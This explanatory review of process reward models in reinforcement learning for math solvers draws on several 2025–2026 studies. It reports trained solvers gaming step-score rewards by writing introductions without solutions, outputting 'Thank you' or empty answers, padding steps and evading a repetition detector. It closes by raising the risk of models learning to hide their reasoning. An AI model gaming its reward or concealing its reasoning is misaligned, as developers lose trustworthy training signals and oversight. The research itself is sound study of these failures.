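Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K. It was good for its time, with an average first-error F1 of 57.5 on *ProcessBench*. They then used it to train three Qwen2.5 solvers on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of the training used only step scores, one used only checked answers, and a third used step scores on every problem and checked answers on a tenth of them.

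When the solver was rewarded with the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics solver averaged about 30% on five competition-level tests, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to write introductory thinking, which the process reward model (PRM) scored highly, and to leave out the solution.

The minimum worked much better at first. The same solver reached 49.3% with step scores alone, 48.3% with answers alone and 53.3% with the mixture. PRIME, which derives step scores from checked answers, reached 48.9% with the same base model. The runs with step scores also took about 30% as many training steps as the answer-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

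The mixture's lead is uncertain because almost all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two versions each scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, the three versions averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. But the mixture also beat answers alone with the two other solvers, by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

Training on step scores alone still failed in the end. At about training step 270, the share of right answers fell sharply while the step scores kept rising, and something similar happened in every run of this kind. The solver had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a polite opening line can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each run, so the 49.3% describes the solver before this happened.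 Without an answer key, a developer would struggle to know when to stop training.

A third failure came from how training compared responses. At every step, the team subtracted the average step score of the other responses, so solutions with more steps lost more. The solver learned to write its whole solution as one step, which left no intermediate steps to grade.

Rewarding checked answers prevented the empty responses, but not every failure. In one run that used both rewards and doubled the weight of the step scores, the solver began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted these responses and the PRM didn't penalise them. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no reward hardly helped, because the solver began repeating itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

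Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the same divergence with published PRMs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on AIME problems using only step scores as the reward. With a Skywork PRM, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. About 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the team rephrased the trained solver's responses without changing the mathematics, which means that much of the gain had come from style.

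When the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the solver reached a perfect reward within 100 training steps, but its accuracy was zero. It had learned to output a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, much like the last row of the table above. This PRM had a first-error F1 of 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, far above that of the PRM in *Stop Summation*, yet training failed sooner, probably because the problems were too hard for the solver. A solver this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had little to gain from trying, whereas the solvers in *Stop Summation* improved by seven to ten points before their training failed.

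### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving PRMs out

DeepSeek had already decided against step scores for its reasoning model R1, whose traces appear in several of the studies above. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists PRMs among the unsuccessful attempts from early development and gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
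- A PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

The first two reasons are specific to step grading, and researchers' trouble with step boundaries and labels supports them. The third applies to any learned reward. DeepSeek also declined to use learned outcome models for reasoning tasks. It rewarded R1-Zero, the first version, only for right answers and correct formatting. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, which shows that a large solver can improve this much without step scores.

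For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek did use learned reward models. It limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. So even if long training on learned rewards inevitably leads to reward hacking, shorter training on them may still be worthwhile. DeepSeek also says in its report that its failures with PRMs don't prove that PRMs can't work.

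### Step scores only where answers give no signal

Training on answers has a weakness on hard problems. DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of solutions to the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, as TIPS does. If all the solutions are wrong, the solver learns nothing from the problem. With groups of eight, a solver that succeeds 5% of the time gets every answer wrong in 66% of groups.

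*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores to fill this gap. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the method bases the reward only on whether each answer is right. When every answer is wrong, it uses the PRM's step scores instead. It gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, then subtracts the average of these sums over the group and divides by their standard deviation. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter solver found no right answer for 45.6% of MATH problems, so the step scores were often needed.

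The paper reports average relative gains of about 20% for this solver and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. By this measure, solving one more of the 30 AIME problems counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy over six tests rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller solver and 1.6 for the larger. The next table gives the smaller solver's averages, calculated from the paper's results.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
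|---|---|
| Answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Answers only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards, on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups matters far more than the formula for combining its scores. Even the crude method of multiplying the scores improves from 10.0% to 26.7% with this restriction. VeriGate scores only 1.2 points higher than Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores. That is a small gain given that VeriGate requires running a 7-billion-parameter PRM.

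VeriGate also sums later scores, the practice that Cheng and colleagues blame for early collapse. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group together changes nothing, but padding one solution changes only that solution's sums, so the proof doesn't cover it. If the flawed algebra solution and its padded version are in one group, the average sum is 5.3. Every step of the short version falls below that average, while the step x = 2 in the padded version has a sum of 10.1. Training would then make the same error more likely when padding follows it. VeriGate's restriction limits the damage, because one right answer in the group switches the PRM off.

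The design has two other limits. The paper's plots show that the PRM's scores match correctness reasonably well on ordinary MATH problems but much less well on harder ones, which are the problems where every answer is wrong. And because only the answers determine the reward in groups that mix right and wrong answers, a right answer that rests on a wrong step earns as much as a sound solution, even though this is the case where a missed error matters most.

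A reward built from fixed rules avoids the second limit. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, check particular items in an agent's record, such as whether a quoted passage appears in its source or an arithmetic equality holds. Their reward is

R = wE + (1 − w)P,

where E is the score for the final answer, P is the score for the intermediate checks, and w sets the balance. The rule checks still distinguish between solutions when all the answers are right. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several documents, a 4-billion-parameter solver reached 60.2%, compared with 57.7% for GRPO on answers alone.

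Padding a solution with extra steps can't raise P above 1, but it could still hide an error. If all checks count equally, a solution with one true and one false equality scores 0.5, and adding eight trivial true equalities raises the score to 0.9.

### A verifier that keeps learning

In *Stop Summation*, *Reward Under Attack* and *VeriGate*, the PRMs that supplied the step scores stayed fixed while the solver changed. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) ask in *Verify to Amplify* what a verifier could guarantee if it kept learning. In their model, traces arrive one at a time, and the solver may adapt each trace to the verifier's earlier verdicts. The verifier names the first wrong step or accepts the trace, then learns the true answer from an expert. They count misses and false alarms separately, and ask how few total mistakes the verifier can make when the number of misses is capped.

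Suppose a solver uses 100 rules, one of which is invalid, and the verifier doesn't know which. If the verifier must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject each rule the first time it appears, which can cause up to 99 false alarms. If it is allowed one miss, meaning one wrong step accepted, it can accept every rule until the invalid one appears and make no other mistake. The second policy is better if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, but the first is better if a miss is as bad as 200. Balcan and colleagues prove that allowing one more miss can remove an arbitrarily large number of false alarms, and they define a quantity that gives the best possible trade-off for any class of verifiers.

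They argue that misses usually do more harm than false alarms when a verifier guides a solver step by step. After a false alarm, the solver tries again, but after a miss it builds on the error. Suppose a solver writes a correct next step 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct steps and 2% of wrong ones. If the solver retries until the verifier accepts, it gets all ten steps of a solution right 57% of the time, compared with about six times in a million without the verifier. Halving the rate of misses to 1% raises the 57% to 75%, while halving the rate of false alarms to 10% raises it only to 60%.

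The theory also shows that it is risky to train a verifier on a fixed set of past traces, as developers usually do. If the verifier flags even one correct step as wrong, the solver can shift to a different kind of solution, with errors that are rare in those traces. In the worst case, a verifier trained this way misses many more errors than one trained on traces shaped by its own verdicts.

These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. Some verifier in the class must agree with the expert on every step, and the expert must locate the first error in each new trace. Having an expert do this is the expensive relabelling that DeepSeek wanted to avoid, although a complete set of correct traces for each problem can replace the expert. The results on improving a solver apply to one that responds to feedback but doesn't train on it. The verifier also checks only whether steps are valid, so a solver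 that writes valid but unhelpful steps and never reaches an answer would pass.

### What training on answers alone leaves out

Rewarding only answers keeps a model from exploiting step scores, but it doesn't directly reward correct reasoning. In the early DeepMind study, a solver trained this way made more wrong steps in reaching right answers than one trained to imitate people. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured two related properties on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles.

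The first, causal importance, indicates whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The team cut the reasoning off after each token and computed the probability p_k that the solver would still give its final answer. The measure is the average difference between p_k and the probability after the full reasoning, p_T:

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)],

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. A value of zero means that the solver had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

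The second property, sufficiency, means that a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. After the answer was removed from the text, GPT-4o-mini inferred it twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts agree.

After a 3-billion-parameter Qwen solver was trained on answers alone, causal importance had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Most of the declines were on tasks where the solver didn't need to reason in writing. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a solver trained to answer immediately did about as well. Both measures reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The declines are therefore a concern mainly for tasks with shortcuts, and less so for hard mathematics, where a solver usually needs the written steps.

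Neither measure shows whether the steps are correct. The face-mask solution could count as sufficient because a reader can follow the reasoning from its false step, "there are 2 days in a day", to 12.

The problem also has fairly easy remedies. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the solver on 64 worked explanations by a stronger model, and sufficiency then ended at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either measure to the answer reward also improved the reasoning, with little or no loss of accuracy. A solver could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the team removed such copies before scoring.

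A laboratory may still prefer not to grade private reasoning, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning could learn to hide how it reaches its answers. If the laboratory leaves that reasoning ungraded, step verifiers can grade only the solution shown to the user. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, its reward model similarly scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. Its safety reward model, however, scored both the reasoning and the summary.
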